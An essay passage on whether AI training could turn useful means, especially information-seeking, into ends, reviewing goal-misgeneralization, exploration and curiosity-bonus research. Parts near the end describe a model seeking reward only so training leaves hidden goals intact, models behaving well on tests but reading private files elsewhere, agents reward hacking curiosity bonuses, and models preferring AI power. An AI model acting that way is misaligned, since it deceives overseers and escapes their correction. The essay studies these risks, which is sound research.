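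Following the gradient on average can also be extremely slow. In a network with N parameters, only about 1/√N of a typical random mutation lies along the gradient, or about a millionth if the network has a trillion parameters. In a later comment, Pope argued that methods with access to a system's internals, such as gradient descent, control it better than methods that only try variants, even if the people using them don't understand how the system works.

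Whether a process produces curiosity depends more on what it changes than on how it searches. The mutations in the proof alter the network that does the task, whereas mutations in animals alter a genome, which then builds a learner. Researchers have also used gradient ascent to adjust only an agent's reward function, and this still found useful inner rewards. A gradient can therefore produce drives if it has to change behaviour through a learner's rewards, and mutation need not produce them if it can change behaviour directly.

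### Long reasoning as a second level

Language models now often reason at length before they answer, trying one approach and switching to another if it fails. Reinforcement learning then scores the result. A reader of Pope's essay suggested that this comes close to Pope's conditions for repeating human evolution, because the model does much inner problem-solving before each outer update and no one intervenes along the way.

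The gap between the levels is smaller than in humans. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an attempt at a task can often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even if every token counted as a step of learning, that would be several thousand times fewer than the 1.2 billion steps in Pope's estimate. But the gap is still large, and a model that spends hours on an unfamiliar program has time to benefit from finding out how the program works.

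Another reader pointed out that the comparison still fails in two ways. Training can change a model according to what its reasoning contained, while selection can't encode what an animal saw in its offspring's genome. A model also begins each task with everything it learned before, including concepts of what people value, whereas an animal begins life with almost no knowledge.

Byrnes had considered a system like this in 2021. He allowed that the evolutionary comparison might hold for a model that started with a lot of knowledge and could keep adding to it indefinitely without further training, but he doubted that training would produce one. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about a biology textbook that it can consult. The more biology its parameters already contain, the less it gains from reading the book. This problem didn't arise in evolution because a genome can't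 hold a textbook's worth of facts, so animals had to learn them.

If Byrnes is right, knowledge in the parameters partly replaces curiosity, since a model that already knows chemistry has less reason to explore it. But the model would still have to investigate things it can't learn in pretraining, such as which line a programmer changed this morning. Pressure to investigate would then be strongest for facts about the task at hand, such as the contents of a file or the state of a machine, and weak for facts about the world in general, whereas animal curiosity isn't restricted in this way.

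Even with two levels, training can act on a model's investigations without first giving it an inner reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning known as policy gradient, one attempt at a task changes the parameters in proportion to

A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to its action aₜ in situation sₜ, and A is how much better the attempt scored than the average. The sum includes every action in the attempt. If opening the error log tends to come before success, training makes the model more likely to open it in that situation. Selection could strengthen a habit like this only by altering genes that influence how a brain develops or what it finds rewarding.

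### What dogs add

In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, one writer compared AI training to selective breeding and cited dogs as a reassuring case. Over roughly ten thousand years with people, dogs developed strong hormonal responses to human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. The writer also argues that breeding resembles AI training in a way that learning within a person's lifetime does not, because breeders and developers can choose what to reward, while a person's reward circuitry is fixed and can make cheating or cruelty feel good.

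On the same account, gradient descent should work better than breeding, because breeders have to wait for useful variation. A language model can also represent the concept of what people want from a companion, which a dog's genome doesn't contain, and training can connect that concept to the model's behaviour.

Dogs give more reason to worry that useful means can become ends. Shepherds use herding to get sheep into the pen, but border collies that have no sheep often try to herd children or cars. Careful selection for a useful behaviour appears to have produced an animal that pursues it even when it serves no purpose. If developers reward successful software repairs, investigation is a means to their goal, as herding is to the shepherd's.

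But the main limit on natural selection also applies to breeding, which can't edit an animal's brain directly. A breeder can only choose the parents, so an urge to chase and circle may be far easier to produce than a dog that understands what the shepherd wants. Collies show that unwanted drives can appear even when humans choose what to select for, but the example doesn't show what happens when training can edit the network itself.

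### How much a training signal can teach

How finely training can shape a model's investigations also depends on how much information the training signal carries. During pretraining, a model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and finding out which token it was supplies −log₂ p bits. A completely untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens would get about 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model finds out only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, this supplies on average

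H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is never more than 1. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, compared the two quantities in 2025, treating each answer as a single token for simplicity.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

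The information gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning is wider on real tasks, because pretraining gives feedback on every token while an outcome reward arrives once per attempt. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a model absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token from reinforcement learning when attempts run to thousands of tokens. This implies that a very small set of adjustable parameters should be enough to hold what reinforcement learning adds, and the company tested whether it is.

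Thinking Machines trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most 320,000 bits from the rewards. The original parameters were frozen, and only a small add-on with about 3 million parameters was trained. The model did as well as one trained with every parameter free to change. This result fits the estimate but does not prove it, since a small add-on might also be enough for other reasons.

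Thinking Machines also gives a larger example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It learned from about 5.3 million attempts, and so from at most 5.3 million bits of reward. A model can store far more than that from pretraining. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, and calculates that it has about 3 bits of storage per token. That figure counts every bit used to store the parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-4 would have only about 0.4 bits per token, but its total storage would still be more than 600,000 times what DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have learned from its rewards.

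The figures for reinforcement learning look much more like those for natural selection. Worden's formula limits selection to 1 bit per generation when each pair has four offspring, and a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts before each update, so each update could use up to 512 bits. That is close to the 600 bits per generation in Hledík and colleagues' example. Over the whole training run, the maximum was 5.3 million bits, about half of Worden's upper limit for the information that selection has added to any animal's brain design. These researchers define information differently, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

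### Whether reinforcement learning is closer to selection

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than to pretraining in the amount of information it receives. Reinforcement learning and natural selection also both depend on the result of a long series of actions, without specifying how to achieve it. But unlike the first animals with brains, a pretrained model does not start reinforcement learning from nothing.

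*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers a speculative explanation for why reinforcement learning can have such large effects with so few bits of information, sometimes producing strong gains in as few as ten updates. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it concerns things like the next word in a sentence and has little to do with succeeding at a particular task, whereas a reward's single bit indicates whether the model succeeded. Since the pretrained model can already do most of what the task requires, the reward only has to change it slightly. The same reasoning explains why reinforcement learning usually fails when the model almost never succeeds at the start.

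On this explanation, rewards mainly strengthen or weaken ways of investigating that a model already has. Natural selection had to develop the mechanisms of curiosity over many generations, whereas a language model may have learned ways of investigating from human writing before it receives its first reward.

The two stages of training are also becoming less distinct. *RLP*, a method for adding reinforcement learning to the end of pretraining, has a model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next part of a text. The reward is information gain, measured by how much the reasoning improves the prediction. This gives reinforcement learning a signal from ordinary text, without waiting for the result of a long task. It does not reward curiosity about the world, because the model reasons about a text it already has instead of looking for new information.

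The limited feedback in reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect general drives. A change that makes a model more inclined to look around could help on thousands of tasks, and the rewards from all of them would reinforce it. A habit that helps only after one kind of error would get feedback much less often. Training might therefore strengthen the general tendency first, even though the network has room for both.

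But the shortage of information does not make this outcome inevitable. Suppose that tying an investigation to the right cue takes 20 bits, enough to pick one cue from about a million. The 320,000 bits in the mathematics experiment could then specify up to 16,000 of these habits. In practice, much of that information would go to other skills or be lost in noise, but the model would need fewer than 20 bits per habit if pretraining had already taught it which cues tend to matter.

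## Whether useful means become ends under gradient descent

The argument's fourth premise is that training will turn some useful means into ends. Researchers can test this more directly than they can test claims about evolution. They can train an agent on a task where some means is useful, then make that means useless and see whether the agent still pursues it.

### What an update strengthens

A policy-gradient update makes the actions in a better-than-average attempt more likely by strengthening whatever computations in the network produced them. A plan, a habit and a reaction to a colour can all gain strength if they led to the same rewarded action.

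Suppose an agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It earns 1 point for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Keys earn nothing by themselves. When the agent sees a key, it picks it up with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + by)).

Here x is 1 whenever a key is in view, and y is 1 only if there is also a chest that still needs a key. The weight a corresponds to the policy "get keys", and b to "get keys to open chests". If the agent takes the key and the attempt scores A points above average, the update adds ηA(1 − p)x to a and ηA(1 − p)y to b, where η is the step size.

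If chests outnumber keys in every training maze, x and y are both 1 each time the agent sees a key, so a and b always change by the same amount. Suppose both start at 0 and training stops when they add up to 4. Each weight is then 2, and the agent takes 98% of the keys it sees. In a maze where the agent already holds enough keys for every chest, y is 0, but it still takes 88% of the useless keys it sees.

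The split is even because the two signals are equally strong. If x is 2 instead of 1 when a key is in view, the updates to a are twice as large, and so is the effect of a on the agent's choice. "Get keys" then contributes 3.2 of the final 4, and the agent takes 96% of useless keys. If y is 2 and x is 1, the agent takes 69% of them. The rewards are the same in all these cases, so how often the agent takes useless keys depends on which signal is stronger inside the network.

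Whole strategies can tie in the same way. Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests, each object takes 4 steps to reach, and the agent has 50 steps. One agent collects only as many keys as it can use, while another collects every key before it opens any chests. Both collect 5 keys in 20 steps, open 5 chests in the next 20 and score 5. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the first agent scores 5 again. The second takes 40 steps to collect all the keys, opens only two chests in the remaining 10 and scores 2. Training on more mazes of the original kind would never give either agent an advantage.

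### The keys-and-chests experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a neural network on a task Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. They trained the network for 200 million steps on computer-generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

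The result supports the fourth premise better than most experiments on unintended goals do, because the keys helped the agent earn the reward rather than just happening to accompany it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it encountered them more often than it earned rewards.

It is harder to tell whether the agent wanted keys for their own sake or still treated them as a way to open chests, as they had been throughout training. A person who wrongly believed that keys were still useful would drop the belief on noticing that there were no chests left to open. This network had fixed parameters and no memory of earlier moments, so it could not correct itself in that way. In an agent this simple, there may be no real difference between a drive for keys and a mistake about their usefulness.

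Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the word "goal" can be imprecise when applied to such agents. They trained an agent in a game where a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. The agent's network had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall passable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. It acted as if its goal was to move right, although its reward estimates suggested that its goal was to reach the wall.

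### How many exceptions training needs

Training can separate the two policies if some mazes have spare keys. Such a maze gives x = 1 and y = 0 in the earlier formula. Taking a spare key wastes time, so A tends to be negative, and the update lowers a without changing b. Ordinary mazes then raise both weights again. Over many updates, "get keys to open chests" replaces "get keys".

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how many exceptions this takes. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and exceptions had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were exceptions. In another game, where a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese rather than the dish that usually held it, 1% was enough.

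Their explanation is that rare mistakes lower the average score only slightly. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of exceptions in training. Even an agent that scored 0 on every exception would lose at most α from its average. So if α is no larger than ε, and training stops anywhere within ε of the best possible average, training can stop at an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. In the 50-step example, the agent that collects every key loses 3 points out of 5 on an exception. If 1% of mazes are exceptions, that lowers its average score by only 0.6%. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

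Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to train the agent with a program that looks for mazes where its regret is high. Regret is the best possible score in a maze minus the agent's score. An agent that collects every key has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 3 in the exceptions, so the program will present it with more exceptions. They proved that an agent trained to keep its worst-case regret low must do nearly as well as possible in any mix of the available mazes. In practice, the program has to estimate the best possible score. One version used the agent's best score so far, which was an unreliable estimate in mazes with few chests, and this version did worse than standard training. When the best possible scores were calculated exactly, the most flexible version worked even when exceptions were extremely rare.

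In every software repair task, a language model reaches a point after which reading more files is useless. Training corrects a habit of reading past that point only if the extra reading lowers the reward. If developers score only the final repair and there are steps to spare, a model that reads ten unnecessary files gets the same reward as one that stops in time. A tight step limit or a penalty for long attempts would lower the reward of the model that reads too much.

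### Agents that learn to explore

Some agents learn to gather information without any reward for doing so. In meta-reinforcement learning, developers train a network with memory on many short games that share a structure but differ in details. The trained network then learns each new game in context.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave such an agent eleven levers and five pulls. One lever paid 5 points, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which lever paid 5. Pulling this last lever first brought 0.55 points on average, against 1.4 for picking one of the other ten at random. The agent learned to pull it first anyway, then pulled the 5-point lever four times. This earns 20.55 points on average, against about 11 for searching through the other ten levers one at a time.

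Wang and colleagues did not reward the agent for information. They encouraged it to vary its actions early in training, but reduced this to zero by the end. They also pointed out that animals give up immediate reward for information, and cited the macaque experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka. The comparison is misleading, because the agent could use what it learned on the next pull, while the macaques could do nothing with their information.

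Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained agents to maximise their total reward over several rounds of the same game, so a discovery in one round could increase reward in the next. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the need to explore as implicit in this objective. In a game with ten levers and 100 pulls, the agent scored 83.5 points on average, compared with 77.1 for a simple rule that always picked the lever with the best record. The Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem, scored 82.8. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the agent scored 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same type of network matched the index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not from what the network could represent.

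Language models can also learn to search in this way. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a search agent that earned reward only for a correct final answer. This training expanded the range of questions the agent could answer more than training that added a bonus for unusual searches. The comparison is imperfect because a computer fault stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The original model also varied its searches a great deal before training, which left the bonus little to add.

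### When learned exploration disappears

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, examined which conditions this kind of exploration requires. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose among three levers and to cross a small grid with hidden dangers. They used recorded random play and a method that estimates the value of each action, so the training did not strengthen an existing habit of exploring. The levers' odds or the grid stayed the same for a random number of episodes before changing. On their scale, random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the best strategy scores 1.

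| Average episodes before a change | Score with levers | Score on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agent also needed memory. When the researchers cut the text it could look back on from 1,024 tokens to 32, its score with levers fell from 0.70 to about zero. On the grid, where each episode took up more text, a cut to 256 tokens was enough to lower the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

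Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes when tasks do not repeat or the agent cannot remember them. But they judged exploration mainly by the reward it brought. If the levers' odds change after every pull, no strategy can beat random choice on average, so even an agent that explored compulsively would score about zero. A low score therefore shows that exploration no longer increases reward, but the agent may still be exploring. A better test would be to train an agent in a stable world, move it to one that changes after every pull, and count how often it still tries unfamiliar levers.

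They had also expected exploration to depend on training that gives an agent credit for later rewards. On the grid, removing this credit lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, but with levers it made no appreciable difference. They suspect the model's estimates vary almost at random when it has little evidence. Because the agent picks the lever with the highest estimate, it would try different levers at first and settle on one as evidence accumulates. This resembles Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent draws a random guess about each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the best guess.

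If this account is right, the exploration comes from noisy estimates and happens to be useful. It was never a means to later reward in training, and it is not an end either. It should also continue on the agent's last pull, when nothing it learns can help. An observer could then mistake it for a curiosity drive, although the agent is only trying to pick the best lever.

### Testing for useless exploration

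In theory, a perfectly trained agent would not explore when exploring is useless. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an agent trained to the optimum with the kind of method Duan and colleagues used mimics the best possible Bayesian strategy. Good's ideal reasoner follows such a strategy. Real agents fall short of the optimum, so they might retain a tendency to explore that training never penalized.

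The experiment by Wang and colleagues leaves this open. Their agent stopped pulling the informative lever after the first pull, but a curious agent would have stopped too, because the lever had no more information to give. In training, the agent always had four pulls left after the first, so "pull the informative lever first" and "pull it if there is time to use the answer" produced the same behaviour, as the two policies did in the maze of keys and chests. Testing an agent that knew it had only one pull would distinguish them, since a calculating agent would skip the informative lever and go for the 1.4 points.

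*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes a game with this design, the Horizon Task, which psychologists already use. A player first makes four instructed plays on two slot machines, sometimes playing one machine once and the other three times, and then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine may improve later choices if the player has six, but a player with only one can't use what it learns. A calculating player should therefore favour that machine more when six choices remain, whereas a player with a curiosity drive should favour it in both versions.

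*CogBench* (2024) adapted the task for language models. In the one-choice version, picking the less familiar machine does not always indicate curiosity, because it can also be the better bet. Suppose machines usually pay 50, and the two on offer have each paid 40 on average. A player that gives its prior expectation the weight of one play should expect 45 from the machine it has seen once and 42.5 from the one it has seen three times. Experimenters can correct for this by including games where both machines have paid more than usual, since the same reasoning then favours the familiar one.

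### Selling a model useless information

A more decisive test would let a model give up points for information that cannot affect any choice. For example, a model could pick one of two boxes, with no chance to switch, and the experimenter could then offer to show it what was in the other box in exchange for some of its points. Let V be the information's value for later choices and d the extra value the model places on information itself. The model should give up at most V + d points. Once the choice is final, V is zero, so the number of points it gives up would be an estimate of d.

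A few controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- The experimenter makes the same offer before the model has chosen, to check that it understands when information is useful.
- In some rounds, the model can buy a string of random letters for the same price. If it buys these as readily, it may simply tend to accept offers.
- The price has to matter to the model. Points in an imaginary game may not, but steps from a limited budget for finishing a task probably would.
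- The experimenter explains that the information can't help. If the model stops buying, it had probably misjudged the information's use.

The most direct way to check the fourth premise would be to repeat the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the copy from the end of pretraining already gave something up to get useless information, reinforcement learning would not be the source of the preference. If the model started doing this during reinforcement learning, on tasks that rewarded only results, a useful means would have become an end, or at least a persistent habit. A third possibility is that the tendency rises early and falls as the model gets better at judging what information is worth.

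Some studies from 2026 come close to this test. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could open at most two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing between two options, and the instructions allowed them to open fewer. But the cards were relevant to the choice and had no stated price, so a model that opened as many as possible would only be doing what Good's reasoner does with free information. Adding a price and offering the cards after the choice would make this a test for a curiosity drive.

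*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studies the questions that models ask people in conversation and finds that reflective and exploratory questions can encourage people to stay curious. It measures only the curiosity that models express. A model gives up little by asking a question, and the answer may help it with the conversation, so its questions can't show whether the model values information for its own sake.

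Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied whether models can tell which information matters. They replaced facts that a decision required with irrelevant text and trained models to recognise when they could not justify any action. The models learned to do this, so training can teach a model to distinguish missing information that affects a decision from extra context. A curious model could still want the extra context even if it knew that context was irrelevant.

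### What stated preferences can show

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The full list had 500 outcomes. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that a model prefers x to y with probability

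Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Coherent preferences are not enough to show which things a model values as ends. A person may consistently prefer having car keys to not having them, but only because they want to drive somewhere to get chocolate. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. Suppose a good ending is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the first situation leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second 20%. A model that values the situations only as means should rate them at 0.7 and 0.2. If it also valued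 the first situation for its own sake, it would rate that situation above 0.7.

The larger the model, the closer its ratings came to this pattern of valuing situations as means. The fit stayed poor when unrealistic probabilities replaced the realistic ones, so the closer match reflected how the models expected events to unfold. This is mild evidence against the idea that capable models generally value useful things as ends. But it comes from a small set of scenarios and an average measure of fit, which could easily miss a weak drive for one particular thing, such as information.

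Models' stated preferences may also differ from their actions. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. Choosing between two written outcomes also has no consequences for the model. Mazeika and colleagues think that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger because their training text overlaps. If so, a stated liking for knowledge might have nothing to do with how useful knowledge was in training.

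The same problem affects the results on power. Models moderately preferred outcomes that would give an AI more power without coercion, and this preference did not change with model size. It might be a preference for power itself, or for other outcomes on the list that power would help bring about. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to describe power or knowledge that the model could never use, and test whether it still preferred to have it.

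### Which motives training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, presents a way to predict a model's motives from its training process. It starts from "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what a model does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To compare motives, an analyst diagrams the causal steps from the model's actions, through rewards, to the finished model, and judges how strongly the actions each motive leads to would reinforce that motive.

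On this analysis, very different motives can do equally well in training. A model might want reward itself, or something close to it. It might want something unrelated, such as power long after training, and seek reward only so that training leaves its goals intact. Or it might have several narrower wants that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, stresses that these motives can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

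A curiosity drive could be part of the patchwork. According to the original essay, intermediate goals that help cause reward, such as gathering resources in coding tasks, do not maximise reward on their own. The same applies to information. A software-repair model that wanted only information would read files forever and never submit a repair. If it also wanted to pass the tests, it could earn full reward, but only if the two desires had the right strengths, like the rewards for opening boxes and for eating in the box world.

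Whether such a patchwork survives depends on how varied the training is. In an unfamiliar task, narrow wants may lead the model away from what earns reward, even though it knows what would earn it. When this happens, training weakens those wants and strengthens more general motives. But if developers use only a handful of reward schemes, a few narrow wants may be enough for every task. The patchwork is also faster, because acting on a simple urge takes less computation than working out what each action will lead to.

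The essay also discusses how an instrumental goal might become a terminal one. In its example, a model seeks reward only as a means to some distant goal. If that goal never changes how the model acts in training, the circuitry for it may degrade, and the model may end up seeking reward for its own sake. In the maze of keys and chests, the agent's check for remaining chests could disappear in the same way, because it never changed what the agent should do.

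The argument still needs a pressure that removes unused circuitry, such as a tendency of training to favour simpler or faster computations. In the worked example, the check for chests affects the agent's choices in training as much as the desire for keys does, so updates strengthen both. If the check had no effect on the choices, it would receive no update and, without that pressure, would stay as it was. Researchers could look for such a pressure by training agents far beyond the point where their scores stop improving and testing them at intervals with useless keys.

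Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training always to find the motives that would earn the most reward. Habits from pretraining persist, and a model may never try some behaviour that would have earned reward. What it learns early may also affect what it tries later, and a diagram of a single attempt does not show this. A habit of investigating that forms early in training could last for either reason. The follow-up adds that a model's reflection on its goals may influence them more than anything in the diagram.

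Developers also test models before releasing them and retrain those that behave badly. This could remove a curiosity drive that wasted time or led a model into private files, but testers might mistake a mild one for thoroughness. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* (2026) warns that training can improve a model's results on such tests without changing its motives. A model might learn to stop reading private files during tests but still read them elsewhere, so developers would need to vary the setting as well as how much the model must give up to get the information.

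## Curiosity that developers write in or models copy from people

A model may give up points for useless information because its developers rewarded it for exploring, or because it picked up the habit from the people whose writing it learned to predict. Either can happen without training repeating anything that natural selection did, so the behavior doesn't necessarily mean that the model first sought information because it was useful and then came to value it for its own sake.

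### Rewarding surprise

In some tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random may never find one. Developers can then add a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for novelty, surprise or learning progress. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for its failed predictions. The bonus at each step was

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

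Here sₜ₊₁ is the image the agent sees after acting, and the network φ reduces that image to 288 numbers. A second network predicts these numbers from the previous image and the agent's action, and φ̂ is its prediction. The constant η scales the bonus. The second network keeps learning, so the bonus for a place shrinks as it becomes familiar. The formula closely resembles the crude curiosity reward that a genome could specify with little information.

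If its curiosity were based on raw images, the agent would stay curious forever about leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained φ to help another network work out which action the agent had just taken, which did not require φ to keep details the agent could not influence. When they covered 40% of the image with random noise, the agent still solved its task.

The task was to find a vest in a maze from the video game Doom. Starting 270 steps away, the curious agent learned to find it every time, and an agent without the bonus never did. Starting 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of its training runs, while the other agent still never succeeded. In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only with the bonus got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it from seeing new parts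 of the game.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. In about 75% of the Atari games, one version of the agent scored more points than random play, although points were not part of its reward. The researchers suspect that this is because people design games with points placed where a player who seeks new things will find them. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, neither side had a reason to win, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

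Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a bonus that did not require predicting what would happen next:

r = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖².

The network f has random parameters that never change, so its output for any image is arbitrary. The network f̂ learns to match f's outputs on the images the agent has seen. It matches them well only for similar images, so a large error indicates that an image is new. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

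### The noisy television

A reward for prediction error fails when something stays unpredictable. Suppose an agent's error in a new room is 1 on the first visit and halves with each later visit. The room also has a television that shows black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time. The reward from the room is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, so from the fourth visit onward the agent gets more reward by watching the television.

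The 54-environment study tested this trap by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, although some eventually did. The φ network of Pathak and colleagues did not prevent this, because the agent's own action changed the picture.

A similar but unplanned trap appeared in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would end up in. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image went back and forth between two rooms and averaged only 400 points.

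*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the failure in terms of the value of information. The bonus estimates what the agent gains by looking, on the assumption that errors shrink as the agent learns. The agent learns nothing from watching random pictures, but the estimate stays high. An agent that maximises the bonus is then reward hacking, that is, earning reward in a way its designers did not intend.

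Random network distillation avoids the doorway problem, because f always gives the same output for the same image. Another solution is to reward learning progress, the fall in error from one visit to the next. In the example above, the agent would then get rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and so on for the room, and none for the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a bonus of this kind but still describes reliable exploration around such distractions as an open problem. *BAMDP Shaping* adds that an agent that doesn't get stuck on a few repeating pictures could still get stuck in front of a screen that showed an endless series of new ones.

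### Searching for curiosity automatically

People designed all of these bonuses. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used a computer search to find them instead, which is the nearest artificial counterpart to curiosity arising through natural selection. They started from the hypothesis that curiosity evolved because it encourages exploration early in life, which exposes an animal to experiences that help it later. An outer search chose a small program that produced a reward, and an agent learned from that reward throughout its "lifetime".

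The programs combined up to seven operations from a fixed set, including neural networks that learned during the agent's life. This gave about 52,000 candidates, and the search tried half of them in a simple grid world. It scored each program by how many different squares the agent visited. Only about 0.5% of the programs were clearly better than the rest.

The best program had five operations, and the researchers knew of nobody who had proposed it before. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from what the agent sees, and rewards the agent for moving between situations in which the network predicts different actions. Thirteen of the top sixteen programs were variants of this idea. The top sixteen also worked about as well as published human designs on simulated walking and hopping robots, which the search had never used.

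Alet and colleagues ran another search for the best way to combine curiosity with the task reward, using a game about landing a spacecraft. If i is the curiosity reward, r the task reward, t the agent's age and T its lifespan, the winning formula was

r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) i + (t/T) r] / (1 + i).

At the start of life, t is zero and the formula reduces to i, so the agent learns only from curiosity. At the end, t equals T, and the result is close to r if i is small. The search therefore found a curiosity drive that fades with age, which fits the idea that curiosity prepares young animals for later problems.

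These results support the claim that curiosity is simple to specify, since five operations are enough. They are weaker evidence that a search for something else would produce curiosity. The grid-world search rewarded exploration directly, and every candidate had to work by changing an agent's reward. The spacecraft search is a closer test, because its aim was to land well and curiosity was only a means. But as in the earlier experiments on optimal rewards, the outer process had to act through a learner's rewards, a restriction that developers of language models do not usually face.

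### Bonuses for language models

Researchers have had trouble carrying these methods over to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that the classic bonuses need extra networks, which are cumbersome to add to a very large model. Counting visits to each situation is simpler, but a model almost never writes the same long chain of reasoning twice. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried grouping similar answers and counting the answers in each group. Most answers landed in the same few groups, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty.

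Dai and colleagues instead measured how much a model's own answer surprised it. For an answer of T tokens, their bonus was

B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | o₍<ₜ₎, q),

where π is the probability the model gave to token oₜ after the question q and the earlier tokens. B is large when the model has written something it considered unlikely. They limited the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward, so that the model could not do well by writing surprising nonsense.

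They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks depended heavily on how they reduced the bonus over time:

| Bonus during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Steady decline | 48.7 |
| Gradual decline along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The bonus helped only when the developers reduced it. The gains are small, and two of the benchmarks are contests with 30 problems each, so some of the improvement could be noise.

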